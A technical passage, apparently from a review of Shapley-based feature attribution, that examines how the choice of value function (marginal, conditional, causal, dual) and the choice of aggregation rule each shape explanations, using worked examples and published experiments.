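For models with bounded features, a tolerance matters, and the scores can jump when the input changes slightly. In one of the continuous models of Létoffé and colleagues, both features lie between 0 and 2, and the output does not depend on x2 when x1 is exactly 1. At (1, 1), the scores of features 1 and 2 are 1 and 0. At (0.99, 1), the output varies between 0.92 and 0.99 as x2 changes, so without a tolerance both scores become 1/2. A tolerance of 0.1 restores the scores of 1 and 0 at this input, but at (0.98, 1) both scores are 1/2 even with that tolerance.

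A guarantee also has to hold for every input, however unlikely. A coalition that preserves the prediction for 99.9% of inputs has the value 0, the same as one that preserves it for 1%. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that abductive explanations implicitly treat all inputs as possible and equally likely. Most users would not care if the only exceptions were fifteen-year-olds with driving licences, but an engineer who has to certify that a safety system never changes its decision would want the strict standard.

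The regression tree's ordinary Shapley values are also correct. Someone who learns that x2 = 1 before knowing x1 should raise their expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. Feature 1 gets a value of 0 because its contributions cancel out, so it is a mistake to conclude that the feature has no influence on the output. Early papers on Shapley explanations encouraged that reading, and many users still rely on it.

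### When a different rule is enough

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the failure solely to the value function, but their own example does not support this. The four coalition values of the regression tree determine the whole tree:

- f(1,1) = v(1,2) = 1
- f(1,0) = 2·v(1) − f(1,1) = 1
- f(0,1) = 2·v(2) − f(1,1) = 3/2
- f(0,0) = 4·v(∅) − f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) = −1/2

The game therefore contains the information that feature 1 determines the output, but the Shapley value loses it by averaging over joining orders. Leave-one-out gives feature 1 a score of 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 and feature 2 a score of 1 − 1 = 0. Using only the order in which feature 1 joins first gives feature 1 a score of 1/4 and feature 2 a score of 0, and also satisfies efficiency. Both rules give the irrelevant feature a score of zero without any change to the game.

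Leave-one-out gives 0 to every irrelevant feature, for any number of features. If a feature is irrelevant, the others together guarantee the prediction, so averaging over that feature leaves the output unchanged, and v(all) equals v(all but this one). In the example with 1/8, leave-one-out likewise gives feature 3 a score of 0.

But leave-one-out also gives 0 to relevant features that can replace each other. An example is a model that returns 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, explained at (1, 1). Either feature alone guarantees the output, so both are relevant. With all inputs equally likely, the expected output is 3/4 when neither feature is fixed and 1 when either or both are, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/8, and the guarantee-based game gives each 1/2. A user who switched to leave-one-out because of the regression tree would conclude here that neither feature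 matters.

### Proportional marginal effects

A more careful repair comes from sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, divide the output's variance among the features and want features that the model ignores to get none. Their example is the model X1 + X2 with three standard normal features, where X3 has correlation ρ with X1, and X2 is independent of both.

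A coalition's value is the variance that its features explain. The dual game instead gives a coalition the variance that nobody can explain once its features are missing. For ρ = 0.8, the values are:

| Coalition | Variance explained | Variance lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | 0.64 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 2 | 1.36 |
| X1 and X3 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 and X3 | 1.64 | 1 |
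| All three | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley value gives X3, which the model does not use, ρ²/4, or 16% of the variance. X1 gets 34% and X2 gets 50%. A game and its dual have the same Shapley value, so switching between the two columns would not change these shares.

Proportional marginal effects apply a different rule, the proportional value, to the dual game. This rule also averages over joining orders, but it makes an order more likely if the coalitions that form along the way have small values. The probability of an order is proportional to

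1 / (value of the first feature × value of the first two × … × value of all)

X3 has a value of 0 in the dual game. As a feature's value approaches 0, the probability of the orders that start with it approaches 1, and it adds nothing in those orders, so X3 gets 0. Once X3 has joined, X1 and X2 have a value of 1 each and 2 together, so each gets half of the variance.

The rule works only when applied to the dual game. Applied to the first column, where X3 has the value 0.64, the proportional value would give X3 19.5% of the variance, even more than the Shapley value does. The dual game contains no new information, however, because each number in the second column is the total, 2, minus a number in the first. Herin and colleagues note that both methods can use the same estimated coalition values, so they need the same number of model runs.

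They prove that the largest group of features that the output does not depend on gets 0, and that every other feature gets a positive share. The proof requires that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes the copies at the start of this section. If X1 and X2 are always equal, the dual game is the same for a model that outputs X1 and a model that outputs X2, and the rule gives each feature half in both cases.

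Near copies satisfy the condition, but small estimation errors then greatly change how the credit is divided, as they do with oblique projections. Suppose the model is f = X1 and the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.99. X1 explains all of the variance and X2 explains 98.01%, so their values in the dual game are 1.99% and 0. With these exact values, the rule gives X1 all the credit. If the estimate of the variance that X1 explains is one percentage point too low, X2 has the value 1% in the dual game and gets 1/(1 + 1.99), or about 33%, of the credit.

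The rule also separates correlated features that the model does use. For the model X1 + 2·X2 + X3, with a correlation of 0.99 between X2 and X3, the Shapley value gives X2 and X3 about 45% of the variance each. Proportional marginal effects give them 72% and 18%, which matches the 4:1 ratio of their squared coefficients. The second split describes the formula more clearly, but it depends on two dual values that are only 0.8% and 0.2% of the variance.

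Herin and colleagues tested the method in simulations on a standard nonlinear function of three features, adding a fourth, unused feature correlated with the first. When the correlation was extreme, the unused feature's Shapley share rose to match the first feature's, while its proportional marginal effect stayed at 0. They could draw as many inputs as they needed from a known distribution, which makes an exact zero much easier to detect than in an ordinary dataset.

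For a single prediction, no rule can offer the same guarantee. The models x1 + x2 + x1·x2 and 1 + 3·x1 − x1²/2 have the same conditional game at (2, 1), but their variance games differ. Removing feature 2 loses 1.5 of the first model's variance of 4.25 and none of the second's. Explaining the variance over the whole population distinguishes the models, but it changes the explained quantity as well as the rule.

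### What a rule can recover

For a model with d independent yes-or-no features whose values are equally likely, the average outputs of all coalitions determine the whole model, as they do for the regression tree. There are 2^d coalition values and 2^d possible inputs, and the analyst can work out the model's outputs one at a time. A sufficiently complicated aggregation rule could therefore reconstruct the model and calculate any score from it, including the guarantee-based ones.

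This stops working once a feature has three possible values. Létoffé and colleagues describe a classifier in which x1 and x2 are 0 or 1 and x3 is 0, 1 or 2. It returns 1 whenever x1 = 1, and they explain its output at (1, 1, 2). The Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are 0, 0.08 and −0.5, although x1 again determines the output by itself. The classifier has 12 possible inputs but only eight coalition values.

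Suppose we change the model's output at (1, 1, 0) from 1 to 0 and its output at (1, 1, 1) from 1 to 2. Coalitions that contain feature 3 fix x3 at 2, so neither change affects their averages. For the other coalitions, both changes enter the average and cancel out. All eight coalition values stay the same, but x1 = 1 now guarantees the output only together with x3 = 2. The guarantee-based scores change from 1, 0 and 0 to 1/2, 0 and 1/2. No rule applied to the average outputs can reproduce this change, so an analyst interested in guarantees needs another value function.

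An aggregation rule is by definition a function of the coalition values, so it can recover a fact about a model only if that fact is the same for every model with the same coalition values.

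## When are the two choices not independent?

An analyst can apply any linear aggregation rule to any game, because the rule is a matrix A that multiplies the list v of coalition values, and the product A·v exists however those values were obtained. In this sense, Il Idrissi and colleagues are right to call aggregation distinct from the choice of value function. But the same method can be described by more than one combination of game and rule, and the effect of changing one choice can depend on the other.

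### One method with two descriptions

Suppose an analyst changes a game by a linear formula, v′ = M·v, and then applies the rule A. The result is

A·(M·v) = (A·M)·v

The right-hand side applies a different rule, A·M, to the original game. The new game under the old rule therefore gives the same attributions as the original game under A·M.

The dual game is the best-known example of such a change. It gives each coalition the value lost when that coalition leaves:

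w(S) = v(all) − v(all but S)

In the marginal game of the two-feature model at (2, 1), removing feature 1 lowers the value from 5 to 1, so its dual value is 4. We calculated the table's entries for both games ourselves. The last three columns give the scores of features 1 and 2.

| Game | No features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Both | Include-one | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
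| Marginal | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 4 and 3 | 2.75 and 1.75 |
| Its dual | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 and 3 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.75 and 1.75 |

Replacing a game with its dual swaps include-one and leave-one-out but leaves the Shapley value unchanged. Herin and colleagues explain this through the order in which features join the game. A feature's contribution to the dual game in any order equals its contribution to the original game in the reverse order. They compare this to selecting variables for a statistical model either by adding them one at a time or by starting with all of them and removing one at a time. The Shapley value gives every order the same probability as its reverse, so it is the same for both games.

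Herin and colleagues note that many other rules based on joining orders lack this property. Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value has it, and so does any rule that averages one order with its reverse.

The interaction differs even when the attributions agree. The Harsanyi dividend of the pair is 2.5 in the marginal game and 4.5 − 4 − 3 = −2.5 in its dual, so an analyst would report synergy from the marginal game and redundancy from the dual.

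Published frameworks differ on what they assign to the value function and what they assign to the aggregation rule. In the variance game of the two-feature model, either feature alone explains 2.75, and removing either one loses 1.5. Fumagalli and colleagues would call 1.5 the feature's full effect, their name for leave-one-out, while Herin and colleagues would call it the feature's value in the dual game. The first framework attributes the difference between 2.75 and 1.5 to the rule, and the second attributes it to the value function. Proportional marginal effects, which apply the proportional value to the dual game, can likewise be described as an existing rule on a new game or a new rule on the original one.

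A change can be moved between the value function and the aggregation rule in this way only if it uses the coalition values alone. Switching from the marginal to the conditional game does not meet this condition, because it needs information about correlations that the marginal values may not contain.

### A game behind every removal-based method

Gevaert and Saeys prove that every removal-based attribution method is a linear summary of some cooperative game. This includes methods that their inventors designed without game theory, such as occlusion. The theorem applies to a method that meets three conditions:

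- The attribution is a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of the explained quantity after removing each possible set of features.
- The values of removed features have no effect on the resulting function.
- Removing no features leaves the model unchanged.

Their definition of a game requires the empty coalition to have the value 0. They therefore subtract the value that remains after removing all features, here called c, from the value of every coalition. If a_i(S) is the weight of coalition S for feature i, the attribution is

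φ_i = Σ_S a_i(S) · [ v(S) + c ]

The proof is a simple substitution, because adding c back restores the original values. The definition of a removal-based method already requires fixed weights, so the theorem nearly restates that definition. Gevaert and Saeys prove more in a separate result that shows which methods have fixed weights. For explanations of a prediction, a method has them if its attribution depends only on the outputs after removal, and if both the removal and the attribution are linear in the model. This lets them include LIME for tabular data without calculating its weights.

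Whether the constant c matters depends on the aggregation rule. In the marginal game c is 0.5, and subtracting it gives the values 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 4.5. The Shapley value's weights for a feature add up to 0, so c cancels out. The weights of the mean-when-included rule, which RISE uses, add up to 1, so subtracting c lowers feature 1's score from 3.5 to 3. Gevaert and Saeys prove that c cancels out whenever a method gives no credit to features whose removal never changes any value, or to interactions that involve such features.

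The theorem guarantees that a suitable game exists, but the second condition partly determines which game to choose. In the dual of the marginal game, feature 1 alone has the value x1 + x1·x2, which depends on x2 even though feature 2 is absent. The dual game therefore doesn't count as a way of removing features when the explained quantity is the prediction. Under this framework, the scores 4 and 3 would be called leave-one-out on the marginal game, not include-one on its dual. This convention is useful, but a reader can't check it from the two scores alone.

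### Scores that fit several games and rules

At (2, 1), the conditional game of the two-feature model has the values 0.5, 5, 2 and 5, and its Shapley values are 3.75 and 0.75. By our own arithmetic, the marginal game produces the same scores if feature 1 receives nine tenths of the pair's dividend:

- Feature 1: 1.5 + 0.9 · 2.5 = 3.75
- Feature 2: 0.5 + 0.1 · 2.5 = 0.75

This rule, under which feature 2 joins first with probability 0.9, belongs to the Weber set. Feature 2 scores low in both explanations, but for different reasons. In the conditional game, its value is what one would expect from x1 = 2. In the marginal game, the rule gives feature 1 most of the credit for the product x1·x2.

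Comparing scores at a second input can distinguish the two methods, but only if the share stays fixed. At (1, 2), the conditional Shapley values are 0.75 and 3.75, while the marginal game with the same nine-tenths share gives 2.75 and 1.75. Changing the share to one tenth at this input would make the scores match again.

Some scores do rule out a game. At (2, −1), the model's output is −1 and the conditional Shapley values are 2.25 and −3.75. In the marginal game, feature 1 contributes 1.5 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so no average over joining orders can give it 2.25. If the rule is known to belong to the Weber set, these scores cannot have come from the marginal game.

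The scores for one input cannot show which rule in the Weber set produced them. For any list of scores, one can construct a game without interactions, in which each coalition is worth a starting value plus the sum of its members' scores. Every rule in the set returns those scores for that game. The axioms don't help either, because they constrain only the rule.

### Causal knowledge in the joining order

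Suppose feature 1 causes feature 2, and this explains their whole correlation. An analyst can use this knowledge in the aggregation rule or in the value function.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, put causal knowledge in the aggregation rule. They give equal probability to all joining orders in which known causes come before their effects, and zero to all others. They also describe the opposite version, which puts effects first and favours immediate causes. Their main objection to the symmetry axiom is that it forces an equal split of credit between features that carry identical information, even when one completely determines the other and an analyst may want to credit only the cause.

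Frye and colleagues use the conditional game, because they consider it necessary to represent correlations correctly before adding causal knowledge. In the two-feature model, only the order 1, 2 remains:

- Feature 1: v(1) − v(∅) = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5
- Feature 2: v(1,2) − v(1) = 5 − 5 = 0

Feature 1 gets the full change in the expected output from learning that x1 = 2, including the effect of what this implies about x2. Feature 2 gets only the further change from learning x2. It gets 0 here because x2 equals its expected value given x1 = 2, not because the model doesn't use feature 2. If x2 were 2, feature 2 would get 8 − 5 = 3.

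The researchers applied the method to a neural network that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features, which by our count leaves one in 495 of all joining orders. Sex received a fairly small share of the model's accuracy with the usual Shapley value, but the largest share of any feature, about 3% of the accuracy, when these four features joined first. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses. Both calculations used the conditional game, so the difference in results is due to the aggregation rule.

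### Causal knowledge in the game

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put the same knowledge in the value function and keep the usual Shapley value. A coalition's value is the average output after an intervention on its features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) given do(X_S = x_S) ]

The symbol "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes setting a feature from merely observing it. If feature 1 causes feature 2, setting x1 to 2 raises the average of x2 to 1. Setting x2 to 1 leaves the average of x1 at 0, because changing an effect does not change its cause. The causal game is therefore:

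- v(∅) = 0.5
- v(1) = 2 + 1 + 2·1 = 5
- v(2) = 0 + 1 + 0·1 = 1
- v(1,2) = 5

Feature 1 adds 4.5 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 4.25. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its value is 0.25. Each value averages the effects of intervening on the feature in the two possible orders. Feature 2 gets some credit because setting it to 1 while feature 1 varies freely raises the average output by 0.5.

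Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct effect, through the feature's own input to the model, and an indirect effect, through other features that it changes. We calculate that feature 1 has a direct effect of 2.75 and an indirect effect of 1.5, while feature 2 has only a direct effect of 0.25. The marginal scores are 2.75 and 1.75, so the causal game moves 1.5 from feature 2 to feature 1, its cause.

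Janzing and colleagues' defence of the marginal game also relies on interventions, but these are interventions on a program's input fields. This is why "interventional" often means "marginal" in writing on SHAP, although Gevaert and Saeys use the word for the causal game.

### What each approach can represent

Heskes and colleagues call the choice of joining orders "orthogonal" to the choice between observing and intervening. An analyst can combine them in any way, but the results show that the effect of one choice depends on the other. The table gives the scores of features 1 and 2, which we again calculated ourselves.

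| Game | All orders equally likely | Cause first | Effect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 3.75 and 0.75 | 4.5 and 0 | 3 and 1.5 |
| Causal | 4.25 and 0.25 | 4.5 and 0 | 4 and 0.5 |

The choice of game makes no difference when the cause comes first in the order. The two games differ only in the value of feature 2 alone, and the order 1, 2 never uses that value. Heskes and colleagues prove more generally that the conditional and causal games give the same attributions if only orders consistent with the causal structure count and no hidden common cause links the features.

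Causal and asymmetric Shapley values can differ when a hidden common cause produces the correlation between two features. Setting one feature then does not change the other, so the causal game is the same as the marginal game. Because neither feature causes the other, asymmetric Shapley values do not put either one first, and they reduce to ordinary conditional Shapley values.

| Reason for the correlation | Causal game | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric values on the conditional game |
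|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | 0.5, 5, 1, 5 | 4.25 and 0.25 | 4.5 and 0 |
| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | 0.5, 2, 2, 5 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 3 and 1.5 |
| A hidden common cause | 0.5, 2, 1, 5 | 2.75 and 1.75 | 3.75 and 0.75 |
| Each influences the other | 0.5, 5, 2, 5 | 3.75 and 0.75 | 3.75 and 0.75 |

The last column does not show whether there is a hidden common cause or mutual influence. An analyst who knows which of the two applies therefore has a good reason to put that causal knowledge in the game. Asymmetric values need less information, since a partial causal order is enough.

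A mistaken causal link also distorts the explanation more when it is used in the aggregation rule than in the value function. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features equals 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that feature 1 causes feature 2, although the link has zero strength, the asymmetric Shapley values become 0 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2, because the causes-first rule uses the direction of a link but ignores its strength. The causal Shapley values stay at 1/4, because setting feature 1 still does not change feature 2.

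Heskes and colleagues showed how the two approaches differ in practice by comparing predicted bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., on a day in October and a day in December 2012. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. In the marginal game, temperature received most of the credit on both days, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and causal Shapley values gave credit to both. An experiment of this kind cannot show which division is correct. Heskes and colleagues say that the preference may depend on the context, since people sometimes blame the root cause and sometimes imagine several possible sequences of events.

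### Rules that need a particular kind of game

The proportional value is not linear, so the argument about matrices doesn't apply to it. Herin and colleagues first define it for games whose coalition values are all positive and never fall when a feature joins, then extend it to games where some values are zero. Explained variance meets these conditions, but predictions often do not.

For two features and an empty coalition worth 0, the rule gives feature 1

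φ_1 = v(1,2) · v(1) / ( v(1) + v(2) )

At the input (2, −1), we subtract the average prediction of 0.5 from every value of the two-feature model. In the marginal game, the features are then worth 1.5 and −1.5 alone, which sum to zero, so the formula divides by zero. In the conditional game, they are worth 4.5 and −1.5 alone and −1.5 together. The formula scores feature 1 at −2.25 and feature 2 at 0.75, so each score has the opposite sign to the feature's value alone.

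The proportional Shapley value described earlier avoids this by using absolute values as weights, and gives 1.125 and −2.625 in the conditional game. It is a different rule, although both rules share in proportion to individual effects and agree on two-feature games without negative values.

Herin and colleagues compare two axioms that show why the proportional value needs such games. Under the Shapley value, adding feature 2 changes feature 1's allocation by the same amount as adding feature 1 changes feature 2's. Under the proportional value, the two allocations change by the same ratio. In the conditional game at (2, 1), the features would get 4.5 and 1.5 if each were the only player. The Shapley value lowers both allocations by 0.75, while the proportional value lowers both by 25%. Ratios, unlike differences, lose their meaning when values are zero or change sign.

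Other rules work only when every coalition either wins or loses. The Deegan–Packel index, which political scientists use to measure voting power, counts only minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any one member left. It divides the credit equally among these coalitions, then divides each coalition's share equally among its members. It can't summarise a game with the values 0.5, 5, 2 and 5, because those values don't determine which coalitions win.

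Such a rule suits abductive explanations, the minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. Suppose feature 1 alone is one such set and features 2 and 3 together are the other. The index gives the three features 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the Shapley value of the corresponding game gives them 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) excludes the Shapley value from this task because its formula uses coalitions other than the minimal winning ones. This objection is too strong if the list of minimal winning coalitions is complete, because a coalition wins exactly when it contains one of them, so the list determines the whole game. The objection does apply if an algorithm has found only some of the minimal winning coalitions, because the analyst may then mistake a winning coalition for a losing one.

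## How much does each choice change an explanation, and how stable is it?

Il Idrissi and colleagues call the choice of value function the most significant decision in feature attribution. Sarpong and Commey call it "often the most consequential modelling choice" in methods based on the Shapley value. One way to test these claims is to change one choice at a time and measure how much the attributions change.

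The effect of changing the game or the aggregation rule depends on the other choice. In the two-feature model at (2, 1), the marginal game gives Shapley values of 2.75 and 1.75. Switching to the conditional game changes them to 3.75 and 0.75, a Euclidean distance of 1.41. Keeping the marginal game but switching to leave-one-out gives 4 and 3, a distance of 1.77, so changing the rule has the larger effect here. Under leave-one-out, though, switching from the marginal to the conditional game changes the scores from 4 and 3 to 3 and 0, a distance of 3.16. None of these changes alters the ranking of the features, so a user who reads only their order would see no difference.

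Comparisons of well-known methods rarely separate the effect of the value function from that of the aggregation rule. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Those methods differ in several respects, so the result doesn't show which difference caused the disagreement.

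### Eighty combinations on three datasets

In experiments published in 2020 and 2021, Covert and colleagues varied the two choices separately, combining five aggregation rules (leave-one-out, include-one, mean when included, Banzhaf and Shapley) with five ways of replacing absent features: default values, uniform draws, the product of marginals, the marginal distribution, and a surrogate model that approximates conditional averages. On one dataset they also retrained a model for every coalition. This gave 80 methods, 68 of them new.

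The first dataset was census data on income, with 12 features, and the model was tree-based. The default values were the mean of each continuous feature and the most common value of each discrete one. Covert and colleagues explained the predictions for 256 people with 30 methods and calculated the average Euclidean distance between explanations from methods that differed in only one choice.

Default values and uniform draws produced very different explanations from the other value functions. The product of marginals and the marginal distribution gave almost identical results, which suggests that the features were only weakly dependent or that the model did not capture their dependence. The surrogate was closest to retraining on average, though it occasionally made large errors. On these data, using typical replacement values therefore mattered more than choosing between marginal and conditional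 ones.

The mean-when-included rule gave scores furthest from those of the other rules, but this distance overstates the disagreement because the rule ranks features in the same order as the Banzhaf value. Shapley values were fairly close to Banzhaf values, and about as close to the leave-one-out and include-one scores.

### Tests that reproduce the game

Distances show how much explanations differ but not which one is better. To compare their quality, researchers often use deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with RISE. A deletion test removes features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how quickly the model's output deteriorates. An insertion test starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the resulting curve.

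Covert and colleagues applied these tests to 100 handwritten digits from MNIST and a neural network that classifies them. They explained the network's loss, so a good explanation makes the loss rise quickly in the deletion test, and a higher score is better. Each test needs its own way of removing pixels, and they tried three: setting pixels to zero, using the surrogate, and using a new classifier trained on images with missing pixels. The table gives the deletion scores for explanations that use the Shapley value.

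| Value function in the explanation | Test with zeros | Test with the surrogate | Test with the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 | 0.466 | 0.690 |
| Uniform | 5.003 | 0.720 | 0.833 |
| Product of marginals | 5.611 | 0.888 | 1.060 |
| Marginal | 6.797 | 1.451 | 1.781 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 | 3.151 | 3.728 |

Both columns show scores for the same explanations under different tests. The zero baseline ranks first by a wide margin when the test inserts zeros and last when the test uses the surrogate, while the surrogate moves from last to first.

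Suppose a deletion test on the two-feature model replaces removed features with zeros, starting with feature 1. It records outputs of 5, 1 and 0, which are v(1,2), v(2) and v(∅) in the zero-baseline game. The test therefore scores explanations using the same coalition values that a zero-baseline explanation summarises, which puts explanations based on other games at a disadvantage. Such a test can compare aggregation rules applied to one game, but using it to choose between games is circular.

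This evaluation is only partly circular, because a value function that matches the test doesn't guarantee the best score. In the insertion test with zeros, where lower is better, the Shapley explanation scored 0.125 with the marginal value function and 0.134 with the zero baseline. In the deletion test with zeros, where higher is better, the zero-baseline explanation scored 4.797 with leave-one-out and 10.286 with the Shapley value.

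The new classifier is not fully neutral, even though none of the explanations used it. It was trained on incomplete images, so it learned to predict the digit from whatever pixels are present, which is close to what the surrogate estimates. Covert and colleagues point out that this test still favours methods that approximate the conditional distribution, and that it measures how informative the pixels are, not how the original network uses them.

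More recent work has the same difficulty. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the standard insertion test starts from a blurred image but the standard deletion test sets pixels to zero, so the two halves of one evaluation use different games. In a study of breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were always the top two methods in deletion tests, but their order depended on how the test replaced the removed parts. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates its explanations with two kinds of replacement for this reason. Using two is safer than using one, but if they disagree, the analyst still has to decide which kind of removal matters for the purpose.

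### How much of the variation each choice explains

We can also use the MNIST results to compare the two choices directly. Each version of the deletion test has 25 scores, one for each combination of five value functions and five rules. We split the variation among these scores into a part due to the value function, a part due to the rule, and a remainder that depends on the combination. The percentages are rounded.

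| How the test removes pixels | Value function | Aggregation rule | Particular combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Surrogate | 33% | 25% | 43% |
| New classifier | 20% | 29% | 51% |

The choice of value function dominates only in the test with zeros, where one of the five value functions matches the test exactly. With the new classifier, the aggregation rule accounts for slightly more of the variation than the value function does, and about half of the variation can't be attributed to either choice alone.

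The large remainder comes mostly from the surrogate. In the test with the new classifier, replacing marginal averages with the surrogate raises the Shapley explanation's score from 1.781 to 3.728 but lowers leave-one-out's from 1.054 to 0.300. Neighbouring pixels share much of their information, so once the value function accounts for this, removing a single pixel makes almost no difference and the leave-one-out scores are mostly noise. Covert and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the heat maps and warn that leave-one-out may not be compatible with close approximations of the conditional distribution.

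These percentages describe one network, and some of the apparent effect of the rule is sampling error. The mean-when-included and Banzhaf rules should rank pixels identically and so get identical scores, but they scored 9.508 and 5.636 with zeros in both the explanation and the test. With 784 pixels, Covert and colleagues could only estimate both rules from a sample of coalitions, so either the estimates were inaccurate or the two procedures sampled coalitions with different probabilities.

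In their third experiment, the researchers used gene activity from 510 breast cancer patients to explain how a logistic regression distinguishes tumour subtypes. They explained the loss over the whole dataset and used only 100 genes to avoid overfitting. Most of the 25 methods ranked the same gene, ESR1, first. To compare the rest of the rankings, they trained new models on the top gene, the top two and so on up to the top 20, and averaged the losses. The surrogate with the Shapley value did best, the mean when included did about as well, and include-one and uniform replacement did poorly. The result supports using the surrogate with the Shapley value to select genes, but not to explain how the original regression works.

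In a supplementary result from the same data, Covert and colleagues found that Shapley explanations correlated more strongly with Shapley explanations based on other value functions than with explanations that used the same value function and a different aggregation rule. This counts against the claim that the value function matters more than the rule. Knowing the rule was therefore more useful than knowing the value function for predicting which genes the method would report.

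### Newer comparisons with one choice fixed

Changing the value function can easily change an explanation a lot, even when the aggregation rule stays the same. In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) compared several value functions under the Shapley value on house prices in King County, Washington. For one house of 1,360 square feet, the floor area lowered the predicted price by $97,000 according to the marginal explanation and by $316,000 according to the conditional one. This gap is much larger than one would expect from the census data.

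Two analysts who use the same value function can also get different explanations of the same model if one of them compresses the data. Xu and colleagues computed the marginal version twice, once with all the training data and once, to save time, with a small set of representative records that a clustering algorithm had chosen. Across the test data, the first version gave a lot of importance to the building's grade, a rating of its quality, while the second emphasised floor area.

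Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tried to remove such differences in computation. They compared eight value functions under the Shapley value, including zero and mean baselines, marginal and conditional averages, and two that compare a case with others that received a different prediction or a specified one. They trained a fast approximation for each value function in the same way and checked it against KernelSHAP. The comparison covered two types of model and five datasets on risks such as credit and fraud.

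No value function was best on every measure. The zero baseline did best in the deletion test, where a smaller area is better. Its average area was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the mean baseline. Value functions whose explanations concentrated on a few features tended to do better in the insertion test, but their attributions changed more when the input changed slightly.

The researchers then showed explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight versions made reviewers' decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, though the explanations did make reviewers more confident. Scores for sparsity and faithfulness did not predict which explanations people found clear. So a choice can change the numbers a great deal without changing the quality of the decisions.

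Changing only the aggregation rule can matter just as much. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends machine learning models for a task, using information such as each model's name and written description. The name and description overlap, so removing either one lowers performance only slightly, and leave-one-out makes both look unimportant. Shapley values show that each contributes substantially when the other is missing.

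Changing the rule can also reverse the sign of a score. Fumagalli and colleagues explained how a language model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" gets a negative include-one score because on its own it lowers the model's rating. Its Shapley and leave-one-out scores are positive because it softens the effect of "bad" when both words are present.

In another experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues combined three value functions with the same three rules. They used four normal features with equal correlations and the function

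F(x) = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3

which ignores x4. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 8. With a correlation of 0.9, we calculate the following attributions to the unused feature:

| Value function | Include-one | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline or marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0 |

Switching to the conditional game raises the unused feature's score from 0 to 6.4 under include-one but doesn't change it under leave-one-out. Someone who used only include-one would therefore conclude that the value function is all-important. Within the conditional game, however, the aggregation rule alone determines whether the unused feature looks useless or nearly as important as the others.

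The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Il Idrissi and colleagues make. Under the Shapley value, the choice of value function often changes an explanation greatly, as the house prices and the low overlap between SHAP and nuSHAP rankings on several datasets show. The experiments do not show that it generally changes an explanation more than the rule does. Xu and colleagues and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues kept the rule fixed, so their results cannot show which choice has the larger effect. In the experiments that varied both, the answer depended on the dataset, the measure and the starting point. The rule can only use information that the coalition values contain, which is still a good reason to choose the value function first, but this reason concerns what an explanation means rather than how much each choice changes it.

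### A bound on changes to the input

Two people with almost identical records would expect almost identical explanations. Lin and colleagues worked out how far attributions can move when the input changes from x to x′. Their bound is the product of a factor g for the value function, a factor h for the rule and the size of the change:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance. The factors are:

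| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal value function | g = L |
| Conditional value function | g = L + 2BM |
| Shapley, Banzhaf or leave-one-out | h = 2√d |
| Mean when included | h = √d |

Here d is the number of features. If the input moves by a distance of 1, the model's output changes by at most L. B is the largest absolute value the output can take. M limits how quickly the distribution of the absent features changes as the present features change. Lin and colleagues measure that change by the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

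To derive the bound, we start with a single coalition. Under a baseline or marginal value function, changing x to x′ affects only the present features, because the replacements for the absent ones stay the same, so the coalition's value changes by at most L·‖x − x′‖. Under the conditional value function, the replacements also change. At most a share M·‖x − x′‖ of the probability moves, and moving it can change the output by at most 2B, from −B to B, which adds the term 2BM.

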